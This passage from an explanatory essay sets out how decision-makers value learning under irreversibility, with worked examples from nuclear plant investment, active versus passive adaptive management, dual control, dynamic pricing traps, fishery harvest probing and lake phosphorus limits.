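| $\beta$ = 0.5 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| $\beta$ = 1 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

With neither kind of uncertainty, the critical cost is 8.9 instead of 10 because the firm pays while it builds but receives the value only at the end. Input cost uncertainty of $\gamma = 0.2$ nearly halves the critical cost, so the project has to be worth about twice its expected cost. Even adding technical uncertainty of $\beta = 1$ doesn't bring the critical cost back to 8.9. Pindyck concludes that input cost uncertainty probably matters more than technical uncertainty for most large investments, though some research and development may be an exception.

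This conclusion depends partly on his assumption that technical uncertainty is the same throughout the project. He notes that its effect could be much larger if the early stages resolved most of it. In his two-stage example, if the second stage could cost 100 instead of 4, the expected cost would rise from 3 to 51, but starting would still be worth 0.4. The higher cost doesn't matter because the firm learns about it before paying for the second stage and can abandon the project.

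### Nuclear plants at the end of 1982

Pindyck applied the model to American utilities that were deciding whether to go on building nuclear plants about three years after the accident at Three Mile Island, when construction costs were rising sharply. He valued a finished plant at 2,000 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, in 1985 dollars. The average expected cost was 1,435 dollars per kilowatt. Utilities expected construction to take about ten years, so he set the maximum rate of spending at a tenth of that cost per year. He used an interest rate of 4.5 per cent after inflation.

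The cost estimates came from quarterly surveys of 50 to 60 plants by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Pindyck measured technical uncertainty by how much expected costs differed between plants in the same year. The economist Lewis Perl had already estimated how much of this variation could be predicted from a plant's size, its region or its designer's experience. Pindyck used the unexplained variation, 17 per cent of the average cost, as a lower limit and the total variation, 46 per cent, as an upper limit, which gave a $\beta$ of 0.24 to 0.59.

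To measure input cost uncertainty, he used the yearly changes in the average estimate from 1977 to 1982. The estimate rose by 11 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 7 per cent around this trend. But six years is a short time from which to estimate a trend. If utilities had reasonably expected a rise of only 5 per cent, the standard deviation would have been about 20 per cent. He therefore used a $\gamma$ of 0.07 to 0.20, and attributed most of this uncertainty to changing regulations. The table gives the resulting critical costs in dollars per kilowatt.

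| Technical uncertainty | $\gamma$ = 0 | $\gamma$ = 0.07 | $\gamma$ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 0 | 1,550 | 1,251 | 867 |
| $\beta$ = 0.24 | 1,609 | 1,260 | 871 |
| $\beta$ = 0.59 | 1,881 | 1,293 | 887 |

The average plant, at 1,435 dollars, was worth starting if input costs were certain, but even the low estimate of input cost uncertainty meant that utilities should have waited. The effects of the two kinds of uncertainty also have to be calculated together. A utility that calculated them separately and then combined them could have arrived at a critical cost of about 1,518 dollars instead of 1,293, and started an average plant by mistake. The speed of construction mattered less. With the low estimates of both uncertainties, the critical cost was 1,397 dollars for a five-year project and 1,154 for a fifteen-year one.

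The model also applies to partly built plants, since only the remaining cost matters. At the high estimate of input cost uncertainty, the critical cost was about 60 per cent of the average plant's full cost, so utilities should have stopped work on average plants that were less than about 40 per cent complete. At the low estimate, they should have stopped only those less than about 10 to 13 per cent complete. Pindyck thought the results seemed to justify some cancellations of the time, such as that of Marble Hill in Indiana, which was 35 per cent complete. Cancelling Zimmer, which was more than 90 per cent complete, would be justified only if its remaining cost was far above average.

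The result for half-built plants also depends on Pindyck's assumption, stated in a footnote, that a utility can stop at no cost and resume work later. In the model, a utility stops to wait for costs to fall. If stopping were final, it would have nothing to wait for, so it should keep building as long as the finished plant was worth more than the remaining cost. The average plant met this condition even at the start, when the expected cost was 1,435 dollars and the critical cost without uncertainty was 1,550. The calculation therefore supports suspending work more than it supports cancelling a plant permanently.

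Another weakness of the model is that a firm that waits expects input costs to stay the same, although the average estimate had risen by 11 per cent a year. If utilities expected costs to keep rising, waiting was less attractive than the model implies. If estimates rose because utilities kept underestimating what plants would cost, the figure of 1,435 dollars was too low, and building was less attractive than the model implies.

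### When a larger commitment teaches faster

In Pindyck's model, the firm learns about technical difficulty only while it is spending. But many investments keep producing information after the firm has paid for them. For instance, a company that has built some wind turbines keeps learning about the weather, their energy output and maintenance costs, and it learns faster with more turbines.

Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, model a firm that can increase its share of a project but never reduce it. The project is either good or bad, and the firm receives a noisy signal of which it is. If $p$ is the firm's probability that the project is good and $u$ is its share so far, its belief changes by

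$$dp = \rho(u)\,p(1-p)\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is a random shock and $\rho(u)$ is the precision of the signal, which rises with $u$. The firm learns a little even before it invests, so both independent and dependent learning are present.

Under certain conditions on $\rho$, the best policy is to invest gradually. Each further investment requires a higher probability that the project is good, so the firm invests a little more each time its belief reaches a new high. Until it is fully invested, it needs less confidence than a firm that expects to go on learning at its current speed. In one example, a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, so the firm breaks even at a probability of 0.5. It should make its first investments at a probability slightly below that, accepting an expected loss in order to learn faster. It should commit the last part only at a probability of about 0.96, because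 by then it learns quickly while it waits and has no later investments left for the information to improve.

By contrast, the investor in Tolonen-Weckström's model, who uncovers part of a project's past with each purchase, learns no faster afterwards.

In *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions* (Salmi, Laiho and Murto, 2019) and its successor, *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025), all the information comes from earlier commitments. Expanding now produces information faster for later decisions, but postponing an expansion allows a better-informed choice about it. The first effect is stronger early on, because the planner still has many decisions to make, and the second is stronger later. A planner who learns should therefore commit more than one who learns nothing when confidence is low, and less when it is high.

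If nothing has been built and the planner is too pessimistic to make the first commitment, she never learns anything. If she does start, she may expand a bad project a long way before finding out. Laiho and colleagues derive the chance of this. Suppose the planner starts with some capacity in place and a probability $x_0$ that the project is good, and will expand to a given size only when that probability reaches $x$. A bad project still reaches that size with probability

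$$\frac{x_0(1-x)}{x(1-x_0)}.$$

If an investor starts with a 0.5 probability that a project is good and expands only when that probability reaches 0.8, misleading early results will lead her to expand one bad project in four. She cannot reverse the expansion when better information arrives. Requiring 0.95 would reduce the error rate to about one bad project in twenty, but would also slow the learning.

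### Why firms find it hard to abandon projects

One objection to starting a project in order to learn is that people may not stop when they should. Supporters of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, an expensive canal, told the US Congress in 1981 that stopping after so much spending would waste taxpayers' money. If officials accept such arguments, what they learn from the early stages is of little use.

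Pindyck's two-stage example shows how much this matters. Starting is worth 0.4 only because the firm will stop if it needs the second stage. Suppose there is a probability $h$ that it will go on anyway, paying 4 for something worth 2.8. The value of starting is then

$$0.4-0.6h,$$

which is positive only if $h$ is below two-thirds. The firm can tolerate a fair amount of stubbornness here, but if it is certain to finish, it should never start.

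Stopping can also cost money. If the firm had to pay 1 to clear the site, starting would be worth 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1, so the firm should not begin. Starting is worthwhile only if clearing the site costs no more than 0.8. Exit costs therefore make firms less willing to start a project but more willing to continue one.

Finishing a project that loses money overall can be sensible, even if it looks like an inability to stop. Suppose a firm has spent 1 and needs to spend another 2 to finish a project that will then be worth 2.8. The whole project loses 0.2, but finishing it gains 0.8 compared with stopping, so the firm should finish. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that many supposed examples of the sunk cost fallacy are not mistakes, and that the convincing ones occur mostly in organisations and probably have causes other than individual psychology, such as competition.

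The nuclear industry shows how an organisation's incentives can have this effect. According to *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* (2000), accounting rules determined how stockholders, electricity customers and taxpayers shared billions of dollars of losses on cancelled plants. The rules generally favoured investors, but share prices still fell when utilities announced cancellations, which indicates that investors did not expect to recover everything. A utility that can charge customers for a finished plant but only partly for a cancelled one has a reason to finish even when the remaining work costs more than the plant is worth to society. The money is already spent, but finishing lets the utility charge more of it to customers.

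Incentives can also lead organisations to cancel too many projects. Pindyck cites Jeffrey MacKie-Mason's 1991 extension of Roberts and Weitzman's model, in which investors pay for a project while managers, who know more about its cost, decide whether to continue. Because their interests conflict with the investors', the managers abandon some projects that they should finish.

Recent work also casts doubt on whether firms can review a project as freely as Roberts and Weitzman assumed. In *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026), a decision-maker pays at the outset for the planned scope of a search and must pay again to change it. Such early commitments can make information useless even to a firm that is willing to stop. Suppose Pindyck's firm had to pay half the cost of the second stage before knowing whether that stage would be needed. If it was needed, the firm would have only 2 left to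 pay for a project worth 2.8, so it should finish. The first stage would reveal the same information as before, but too late to save the firm any money.

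## Policies that plan to learn and policies that only update

In the two-period models, the planner can use what she learns only once. A manager who decides every season can use one result many times, so a trial that loses money today may earn it back over decades. Whether she plans to learn or learns only by accident therefore matters more.

### Three managers

LaRiviere, Kling and colleagues (2018), in *The Treatment of Uncertainty and Learning*, compare three managers of a natural resource such as a fishery. The passive and active managers both revise their beliefs after each result, but only the active manager takes future revisions into account when she chooses an action. The non-adaptive manager never revises her beliefs, so she keeps choosing as a passive manager would before seeing any results.

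The active manager has to treat her own beliefs as part of the situation she is managing. Let $x$ be the physical state, such as the number of fish, $b$ her beliefs and $a$ her action. Let $r(x,a,b)$ be the payoff she expects this period, and let the discount factor $\delta$ be the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. She solves a Bellman equation, which splits a long plan into a choice now and the value of continuing as well as possible afterwards:

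$$V(x,b)=\max_a\{\,r(x,a,b)+\delta E[V(x',b')]\,\}.$$

Here $x'$ is next period's state, and $b'$ is the belief she will hold after applying Bayes' rule to the result. The passive manager solves

$$W(x,b)=\max_a\{\,r(x,a,b)+\delta E[W(x',b)]\,\},$$

with today's belief $b$ in place of $b'$. For each action, she therefore leaves out

$$\delta E[V(x',b')-W(x',b)],$$

which is what learning adds to the future. If this term were the same for every action, leaving it out would not affect her choice. It matters when some actions teach more than others, or leave her freer to use what she learns.

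A manager who treats her beliefs as fixed overlooks that she can expect to become better informed and will act differently on good news than on bad. The mistake is easy to miss because her new belief will equal her old one on average. If she gives a project an even chance of being good, for example, she cannot expect to become more optimistic.

Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, define experimentation as the difference between the active manager's action and the passive manager's when both face the same state and hold the same beliefs.

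### A single try that reveals the truth

Suppose a manager chooses each period between two actions. The safe action pays 0 and gives no information. The risky action pays 1 per period if the world is good and loses 3 if it is bad, and trying it once reveals whether the world is good or bad. The discount factor is 0.9, and $p$ is the probability that the world is good.

The passive manager holds her beliefs fixed when she calculates the expected payoff, which is $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$ in each period. She tries the risky action only if $p$ is at least 0.75.

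The active manager knows that she will continue if the world is good and stop if it is bad. Continuing forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and stopping limits her loss to 3. A try is therefore worth

$$10p-3(1-p)=13p-3,$$

so she makes it whenever $p$ is at least 3/13, or about 0.23.

At $p$ = 0.5, the try loses 1 on average this period. It also gives her an even chance of earning a value of 10 from next period on, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 today. The try is therefore worth 3.5 in total, but the passive manager leaves out the 4.5 and stays with the safe action. The table shows what each manager can expect to earn.

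| Chance of a good world | Non-adaptive | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

At 0.8, the passive manager does as well as the active one because the action that looks best to her also reveals the truth. She values her plan at only 2 because she assumes that she will keep trying even in a bad world, when in fact she will stop after one loss. When Bond and Loomis compare the two policies, they value the passive one by letting beliefs change along the way, even though the passive manager ignored those changes when she planned. Without this correction, they would overstate the advantage of an active policy.

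### When the manager can no longer use the lesson

Now suppose a single try in a bad world locks in the loss of 3 per period forever, for a total of 30. A try is worth $10p-30(1-p)$, so the active manager needs a $p$ of at least 0.75, the same as the passive one. She still learns the truth after one try, but knowing it no longer affects what she does, because she would have continued in a good world anyway and cannot stop in a bad one.

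If the loss locks in with probability $\ell$, a try is worth

$$10(4p-3)+27(1-p)(1-\ell).$$

The first part is the value of committing to the risky action forever, given her present beliefs. The second is the value of the information from the irreversible trial, which comes only from its effect on later choices. It equals the 27 she saves by stopping after one loss, multiplied by the chance that the news is bad and the chance that she can still act on it.

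| Chance that a bad try locks in the loss | Active manager tries if $p$ is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.75 |

The passive manager's threshold is 0.75 in every row because she decides without considering that she might stop later. For an active manager who thinks good and bad worlds are equally likely, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of lock-in is below about 26 per cent.

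A short horizon has a similar effect. *Optimal Destabilisation, Active Learning, and the Choice of Step Length* (Frewer, 1985) models a government that chooses policies for two periods, and finds that it has no reason to experiment in the last one because it could never use the results. If the risky action can't lock in a loss but is available for only ten periods, the active manager's threshold rises from 0.23 to 0.32. The threshold is 0.61 with two periods and 0.75 with one.

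### Dual control

Engineers studied this problem before economists applied it to natural resources. Around 1960, the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum pointed out that steering an uncertain system moves it and can also change how much the controller will know about it later. Engineers call a policy that accounts for both effects dual control. In *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, Tse (1974) draws a corresponding distinction between accidental learning, which a controller gets as a by-product of other aims, and deliberate learning.

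Uncertainty can give a controller reason to be cautious, by taking smaller actions whose results are easier to predict. It can also give a reason to probe, by departing from the action that looks best now in order to learn. Jacobs and Patchell (1972) concluded in *Caution and probing in stochastic control* that a good rule may need a term for each.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, give a small example. A controller tries to keep a quantity $x$ close to zero for two periods. It starts at zero and then changes according to

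$$x' = 0.7x+gu+3.5+\text{noise},$$

where $u$ is the control and $g$, the gain, is its unknown effect. The controller's estimate of $g$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. In one version, the cost is proportional to the square of $x$ plus a fifth of the square of $u$, added over the two periods. If only one period is left, the best control is

$$u=-\frac{m\,d}{0.2+m^2+s^2},$$

where $d$ is the value that $x$ would be expected to reach with no control. Since $s^2$ appears in the denominator, more uncertainty means a smaller push. With $m$ = −0.5 and $d$ = 3.5, the best push is 3.9 if the controller knows the gain exactly, but only 1.8 if the variance is 0.5. This is caution. But noise hides the effect of a small push, so a controller with another period to come also has a reason to push harder.

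The table shows the first push and the expected cost over both periods for two initial estimates of the gain, each with a variance of 0.5.

| Policy | Push if $m$ = −0.5 | Cost | Push if $m$ = 0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimate as exact | 5.30 | 17.18 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Passive, allowing for uncertainty | 2.69 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Best push found by simulation | 2.46 | 12.50 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

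When the mean is −0.5, caution provides almost all the improvement. The passive controller still pushes, so it learns about the gain without planning to. When the mean is 0, the direction of the control's effect is unknown, so the passive policy is to do nothing, which reveals nothing about the gain. A trial push of 1.67 is as likely to make things worse as better, but it lowers the expected cost by 27 per cent because the controller can use the result in the second period.

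Frewer describes the same difficulty in economic policy. A government that has always kept a policy at the same level cannot learn the policy's effect from its data, and may have to vary the policy on purpose to find out.

### Splitting the cost of uncertainty

Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, reprints a 1981 paper in which he uses a split that he and Tse had derived earlier. It divides the expected cost of an action into three parts:

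$$J(u)=J_D(u)+J_C(u)+J_P(u).$$

The deterministic part, $J_D$, is the cost if every unknown quantity equals its expected value. The caution part, $J_C$, comes from present uncertainty and future shocks. The current action cannot remove these, but it can make their effects larger or smaller. The probing part, $J_P$, comes from the uncertainty that will remain at later decisions. A passive manager considers at most the first two parts, while an active one considers all three.

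For a single unknown quantity, the probing part has the form

$$J_P=\tfrac12\sum_j \psi_j\,\sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance that remains at time $j$ and $\psi_j$ measures how much that variance harms later decisions. An informative action lowers $\sigma_j^2$. Bar-Shalom points out that actions can also change the weights, even when they have no effect on what the controller learns. This is how irreversibility enters. If an action leaves no later decision to improve, $\psi_j$ is zero, and reducing the variance is worth nothing.

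Bar-Shalom used the split to find out where active learning is worthwhile. In a simulated target interception with six unknown parameters and a cost that depended mainly on the final position, probing made up about 80 per cent of the expected cost. Over 20 simulated runs, an active controller did about 85 per cent better than one that treated its estimates as exact. Caution dominated in one model of the US economy, while uncertainty hardly mattered in another model built from the same data.

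In the interception problem, a large push in either direction gave more information than a small one. The expected cost therefore had more than one local minimum, and a controller that searched only near a passive policy could miss the best trial.

The split is an approximation, and Bar-Shalom described its quality as an open question. An active policy based on a poor approximation can do worse than a simple passive one. In the example with a mean gain of −0.5, the active policy based on the split gave a push of 2.00 and an expected cost of 12.65, slightly worse than the passive policy's 12.53.

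Exact solutions are rarely available. Tse explains that a full description of the controller's beliefs may require an unlimited number of quantities, and that the value of continuing usually has no formula. Bond and Loomis could solve their lake pollution problem because they allowed only two hypotheses about the lake. This let them describe beliefs with a single probability and calculate the best action for each combination of 41 pollution levels and 41 probabilities.

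A passive policy is optimal in one well-known case, where the system is linear with known parameters, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. The controller's actions then do not affect how accurately it can estimate the state, so probing has no benefit.

### How learning can stop for good

In the one-try example, a passive manager with $p = 0.5$ always takes the safe action and never learns the truth, like the passive oil company that never drills.

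A passive manager can also stop learning while she is still operating. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who offers a price to each customer in turn. The chance of a sale at price $z$ is either $1.4-0.9z$ or $0.8-0.3z$, and she doesn't know which. The best price is 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, the chance of a sale is 0.5 in both cases, so the customer's response doesn't help her tell which case is true.

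The passive seller charges exactly 1 when she gives the second case a probability of two-thirds. As her belief approaches this value, her prices approach 1 and she learns less and less from them. Harrison and colleagues prove that her belief can never cross it. If she starts with even odds, she always gets stuck when the second case is true, and half the time when the first is true. Once stuck, she loses 6 to 8 per cent of the possible profit on every further customer.

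As a simple remedy, the seller in simulations charged an experimental price of 0.5 whenever her belief was within 0.3 of the value at which she would get stuck. Over 2,000 customers, her total loss from not knowing demand was about the expected profit from four of them. Some passive sellers don't need this remedy. With another pair of demand curves, the price that looks best jumps over the uninformative one as the seller's belief changes, so she always learns. Experiments lose a seller little profit because she can charge the next customer a different price. The losses would be much larger if each experiment risked permanent damage.

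Even an optimal policy can stop before it learns whether a project is good. Suppose that in the one-try example 1 and −3 are only average payoffs, and that the result of each try correctly indicates whether the project is good eight times in ten. An active manager who starts at $p$ = 0.5 should try. If the first result is bad, $p$ falls to 0.2. That is below the threshold of 0.23 that applied when one try revealed everything, and a less informative try cannot be worth more, so she stops forever. She abandons a good project one time in four, counting the cases in which good results come first and bad ones later. Stopping is still optimal, because at $p$ = 0.2 another try would cost more than she could expect to gain from it.

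In a bandit problem, a decision-maker chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing several slot machines. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, note that in general, if the options are independent and she discounts the future, even the optimal policy has some chance of settling on an inferior option.

In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) show that a trap like the seller's can also catch an active decision-maker if she cares little enough about the future. Near the trap, her actions reveal little, so her beliefs change only slightly. If a result halves the distance between her beliefs and the trap, later changes are roughly half as large. A step towards the trap therefore slows her learning by a larger factor than an equal step away speeds it up, and her beliefs can settle there. A sufficiently patient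 decision-maker avoids nearly uninformative actions.

Making the trial smaller does not always help, because it can reduce the amount learned in the same proportion as the cost. Loertscher and McLennan observe that when the uninformative action is at the edge of the possible range, such as doing nothing, the cost of a small departure from it and the amount learned are both typically proportional to the size of the departure.

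### Why an active manager may learn less

Active policies can lead to less learning than passive ones, even though an active manager values information. LaRiviere and colleagues report two studies in which this sometimes happened, in both cases when random variation was large. They regard the exact cause as unsettled, but suggest that caution may offset probing. An active manager anticipates that learning will change the risks she faces later, which can make an informative action more or less attractive.

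Bar-Shalom and Tse's example shows that the best policy can make a smaller first push than the passive policy, even though a larger push gives a better estimate of the gain. With a mean gain of −0.5, the best first push is 2.46, compared with 2.69 under the passive policy. The difference in cost is tiny, as it often is between active and passive policies in models of natural resources.

The difference can be large when a trial is irreversible and the information may also come from elsewhere. In the one-try example with certain lock-in and a $p$ of 0.8, suppose that outside research has an even chance of revealing the truth in each period of waiting. The passive manager tries at once. She knows the truth after one period, and her expected payoff is 10 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.2 = 2. The active manager waits for the research, which takes two periods on average, but her expected payoff is about 6.5 because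 she learns the truth while she can still refuse.

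## Probing harvests and pollution limits in models

Each season, a fishery manager decides how many fish to leave uncaught to produce the next generation. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, argued that managers learn what a stock can sustain mainly by harvesting it, because researchers seldom study the most important processes, which appear only over large areas or long periods. Harvests therefore also serve as experiments, although they often provide little information about the stock.

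### Why a steady fishery teaches little

A stock-recruitment curve relates the number of adults left to spawn to the number of offspring that survive to catchable size, called recruits. The Ricker curve is a common choice. Suppose that a manager has left 1 million spawners in every generation and knows how many recruits they produce on average. With spawners $S$ and recruits $R$ in millions, and with invented numbers, the curve is

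$$R = S\,e^{\,1-b(S-1)},$$

where $b$ measures how strongly crowding reduces the recruits per spawner. She thinks $b$ is either 0.63 or 0.3. The table leaves out random variation, and the steady catch is $R-S$.

| Spawners left | Recruits if $b$ = 0.63 | Recruits if $b$ = 0.3 | Catch if $b$ = 0.63 | Catch if $b$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.58 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
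| 1.2 | 2.88 | 3.07 | 1.68 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 4.03 | 0.90 | 2.03 |

If $b$ is 0.63, her present policy of leaving 1 million spawners is best. If it is 0.3, she should leave about 1.8 million, which would increase her catch by 19 per cent. But the two curves coincide at 1 million, so another fifty years of the same policy would not help her tell which value of $b$ is right.

A small change would hardly help either. If random variation in the logarithm of recruits has a standard deviation of 0.5, she would need about 14 generations at 2 million spawners to move from even odds to 20 to 1, but about 340 at 1.2 million. If $b$ is really 0.63, she would also give up more fish in total to get her answer from the small trial, about 15 million compared with about 11 million for the large one.

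Walters concluded more generally that when a manager has kept a stock within a narrow range, some plausible curve always fits the record and predicts better catches outside that range. Long periods of steady management therefore create a case for a probe. *Adaptive Probing Strategies for Age-Structured Fish Stocks* (1983) considers stocks that managers unknowingly hold far below their best size, partly because catches have varied too little to show how productive the stock could be. Correcting for errors in the abundance estimates helped, but not enough for a manager to recognise the overfishing.

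### When to fish less and when to fish harder

Which experiment is informative depends on how heavily the stock has already been fished. In a new fishery, the manager knows roughly how large the stock is without fishing, but not how fast a small stock would grow back. She can find out only by fishing hard. In an old fishery that has kept the stock low for years, she knows how a small stock grows but not how many fish the habitat could support, so she learns by fishing less.

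In *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, Walters and Hilborn (1975) solved both cases numerically for the Ricker curve. In the new fishery, heavy fishing to learn was worthwhile only if the manager already estimated that productivity was high. In the old fishery, a low harvest to learn was worthwhile only at intermediate levels of uncertainty.

Walters later called this calculation a mistake, because it seemed to let a manager wait for a favourable estimate and then make it certain. The objection doesn't seem to apply here, because no policy can raise her estimate on average if her beliefs sum up all the evidence and she predicts new results from those same beliefs. Walters's own book includes an exercise in deriving the simpler calculation under that condition.

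Smith and Walters (1981) applied the approximate split into deterministic, caution and probing parts to stock-recruitment curves. LaRiviere and colleagues cite this work as showing that a probe can be a reduced harvest, which looks like precaution. They add that a probe can also be a heavier harvest if the stock has been lightly fished in the past.

Walters and Hilborn also compared specific experiments for sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in Canada, leaving out the very large runs that come every fourth year. Managers had been allowing about 1 million spawners. The data fitted both a Ricker curve, on which recruits decline when spawners are abundant, and a Beverton-Holt curve, on which they level off. The table shows total discounted catches in millions of fish, assuming that the manager knows the right curve when the experiment ends and then follows the best policy for it.

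| Spawners allowed | Duration | Catch if Ricker is right | Catch if Beverton-Holt is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | indefinitely | 77.2 | 92.4 |
| 1.5 million | 15 years | 77.8 | 108.2 |
| 2 million | 5 years | 75.4 | 110.9 |
| 3 million | 3 years | 71.7 | 110.6 |

Allowing 1.5 million spawners beats the existing policy on either curve. Much of that gain does not come from learning, since 1.5 million is close to the best number on the Ricker curve and gives larger steady catches than 1 million on both curves. By the payoffs in the table, the manager should prefer 2 million to 1.5 million if she gives the Ricker curve a probability below about 0.53, although Walters and Hilborn put the switch at 0.4.

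The durations are the weakest part of this comparison. Walters and Hilborn got them from a game in which one of them secretly picked a curve and the other watched simulated results until he was sure which it was. But the two curves give similar results at 2 million spawners, with 5.5 million recruits for the Ricker curve and 6.1 million for the Beverton-Holt curve. With the random variation they assumed in their other calculations, moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take over 300 years of data, not five. They warned that an overconfident manager could choose an experiment too short to teach anything, and their own shorter experiments seem open to the same criticism.

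Fishing harder to learn about a stock can risk collapsing it irreversibly. Walters describes two curves that imply the same large optimal stock but make different predictions at very low numbers. On one, the stock recovers from heavy fishing, and on the other it collapses irreversibly. A manager should not try to find out which is right, because the answer would not change how many fish she leaves. When the curves imply different optimal amounts of fishing and one predicts disaster at the higher amount, Walters would experiment with heavier fishing only if the manager could detect the damage and the stock could recover quickly.

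### How large a probe, and how long the lesson lasts

Walters reports a calculation that he and Donald Ludwig published in 1981 for a Ricker curve with an unknown crowding effect. The historical number of spawners was 15 in their units, also the best number if the manager ignored learning. With learning taken into account, the best number stayed close to 15 when uncertainty was low and jumped to about 30 when it was high. They found no case for small adjustments in between, which fits the earlier arithmetic on the cost of small trials.

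A probe can be worthwhile even if it would be the wrong action under every model the manager considers. In another of Walters's examples, the manager has two rival models, and the largest of five spawning levels is not the best choice under either. She should still choose it when the stock is at a medium level and she gives each model a probability between about 0.25 and 0.75, because it shows which model is right without risking collapse.

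A fishery manager may not need to calculate the value of information to do well. *Optimum Escapements in the Face of Alternative Recruitment Hypotheses* (1981) found that a simpler rule, which weights the rival recruitment curves by their probabilities but ignores what each action would teach, usually does nearly as well as the best policy. The paper still recommended including regular probing experiments in every fishery plan.

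The benefits of a probe also take time to outweigh its losses. Hauser and Possingham (2008), in *Experimental or precautionary?*, compared the best passive and active harvests of a hypothetical population over different time horizons. Over short and medium horizons, the active manager could be more cautious than the passive one, preferring an action with known, moderate benefits to one with uncertain benefits that were slightly larger on average.

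Active managers sometimes probe less than passive ones, and LaRiviere and colleagues regard the reason as unsettled. An invented example shows what may be part of it. Suppose that heavy fishing yields an extra catch worth three ordinary years of fishing, after which the fishery has to close until the stock recovers. In any closed year, the stock has a 90 per cent chance of recovering if it grows fast and a 10 per cent chance if it grows slowly, and the manager thinks the two cases equally likely. A passive manager uses a chance of 50 per cent for every year, so she expects a closure of two years and fishes hard. But whether the stock is fast or slow doesn't change from year to year, so the average closure is 1.1 years in the fast case and 10 in the slow case, or about 5.6 years overall. An active manager foresees that each year without recovery will make her more pessimistic about the next,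 so she expects this longer closure and leaves the stock alone.

Lessons can also go out of date. If conditions are changing, Walters and Hilborn suggest giving each observation 90 per cent of the weight of the next one, so the manager never has more than about ten generations' worth of evidence. With 2 million spawners in the earlier example, that much evidence would typically take her from even odds to about 9 to 1. With 1.2 million, she would stay near even odds forever. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compares harvest rules for three stocks whose stock-recruitment relationships have changed over time. Rules that adjusted to the changes left more fish in the water in poor periods and allowed larger catches in good ones. These rules respond to change instead of probing for it, but the result means a manager cannot assume that a curve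 she learned by probing will stay correct.

More realistic models are hard to solve. Walters considered a fish stock with three unknown growth and catch parameters, where the manager sees only the catch per unit of fishing effort. It takes ten numbers to describe what she knows, and with just five levels for each, the computer has to find the best action for nearly 10 million combinations. Springborn and Sanchirico (2013), in *A density projection approach for non-trivial information dynamics*, reduced the computation by using a close approximation of the manager's beliefs that takes fewer numbers to describe. In their fishery, the harvest affects both the stock and what the manager learns about reproduction. Learning improved results, but usually after a costly early period. LaRiviere and colleagues add that greater uncertainty can raise the best harvest in this model even apart from learning.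 If the manager's estimate of productivity is low, more uncertainty makes her give more weight to the chance that the stock is much more productive than she estimates.

### A lake that can turn on its manager's predictions

Phosphorus from farms feeds algae in lakes. Above some concentration, a shallow lake starts to recycle phosphorus it already holds, which raises the concentration further. Farmers benefit from a higher limit on the phosphorus they release, but the lake's manager may not know the concentration at which recycling begins.

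Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), in *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems*, described what their subtitle calls "an apparently rational route to collapse". Their passive manager has two rival models of the lake. Bond and Loomis explain that one model has no recycling at any concentration and the other has it at every concentration.

A real lake with a threshold fits neither of the manager's models, so she is misled even though she updates her beliefs correctly. While the lake is clear, it behaves as if recycling never happens, so each clear year makes her more confident that she can safely allow more phosphorus. With the numbers that Bond and Loomis later used, a typical clear year multiplies the odds in favour of the model without recycling by about 2.7, and five such years turn even odds into about 150 to 1. She then allows enough phosphorus to push the lake over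 the threshold. After ten clear years, she would need about ten polluted ones to return to even odds.

Bond and Loomis gave their manager better models. She knows that there is a threshold, and that it is either 0.2 or 0.7 on a scale where concentrations run from 0 to 1. If $P_t$ is this year's concentration and $l_t$ the amount she allows people to add, next year's concentration is

$$P_{t+1}=0.1P_t+0.02+l_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

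plus 0.2 from recycling if $P_t$ has reached the threshold. The 0.02 enters naturally, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation with a standard deviation of 0.14. The yearly payoff is $1.5\,l_t-P_t^2$, and a payoff next year is worth 0.99 of the same payoff now.

If she knew the threshold was 0.7, she would aim for a concentration of about 0.51, which leaves a margin for random variation. If she knew it was 0.2, she would accept recycling and aim for about 0.68, because staying below the threshold would mean giving up too much farming.

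Let $\pi$ be the probability she gives to the low threshold, which she updates each year by Bayes' rule. She learns from the new concentration only if $P_t$ was between 0.2 and 0.7, because neither model has recycling below that range and both have it above.

At even odds and intermediate concentrations, the passive manager allows less phosphorus than she would if she knew the threshold, whichever it was. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) similarly found that phosphorus targets should usually be lower when a lake model includes random inputs, delays and uncertain parameters. The active manager allows more than the passive one at intermediate concentrations, and less when the lake is very clean or very polluted. At even odds, the active manager acts as if she knew the threshold was 0.7, while the passive manager has already switched to a different rule.

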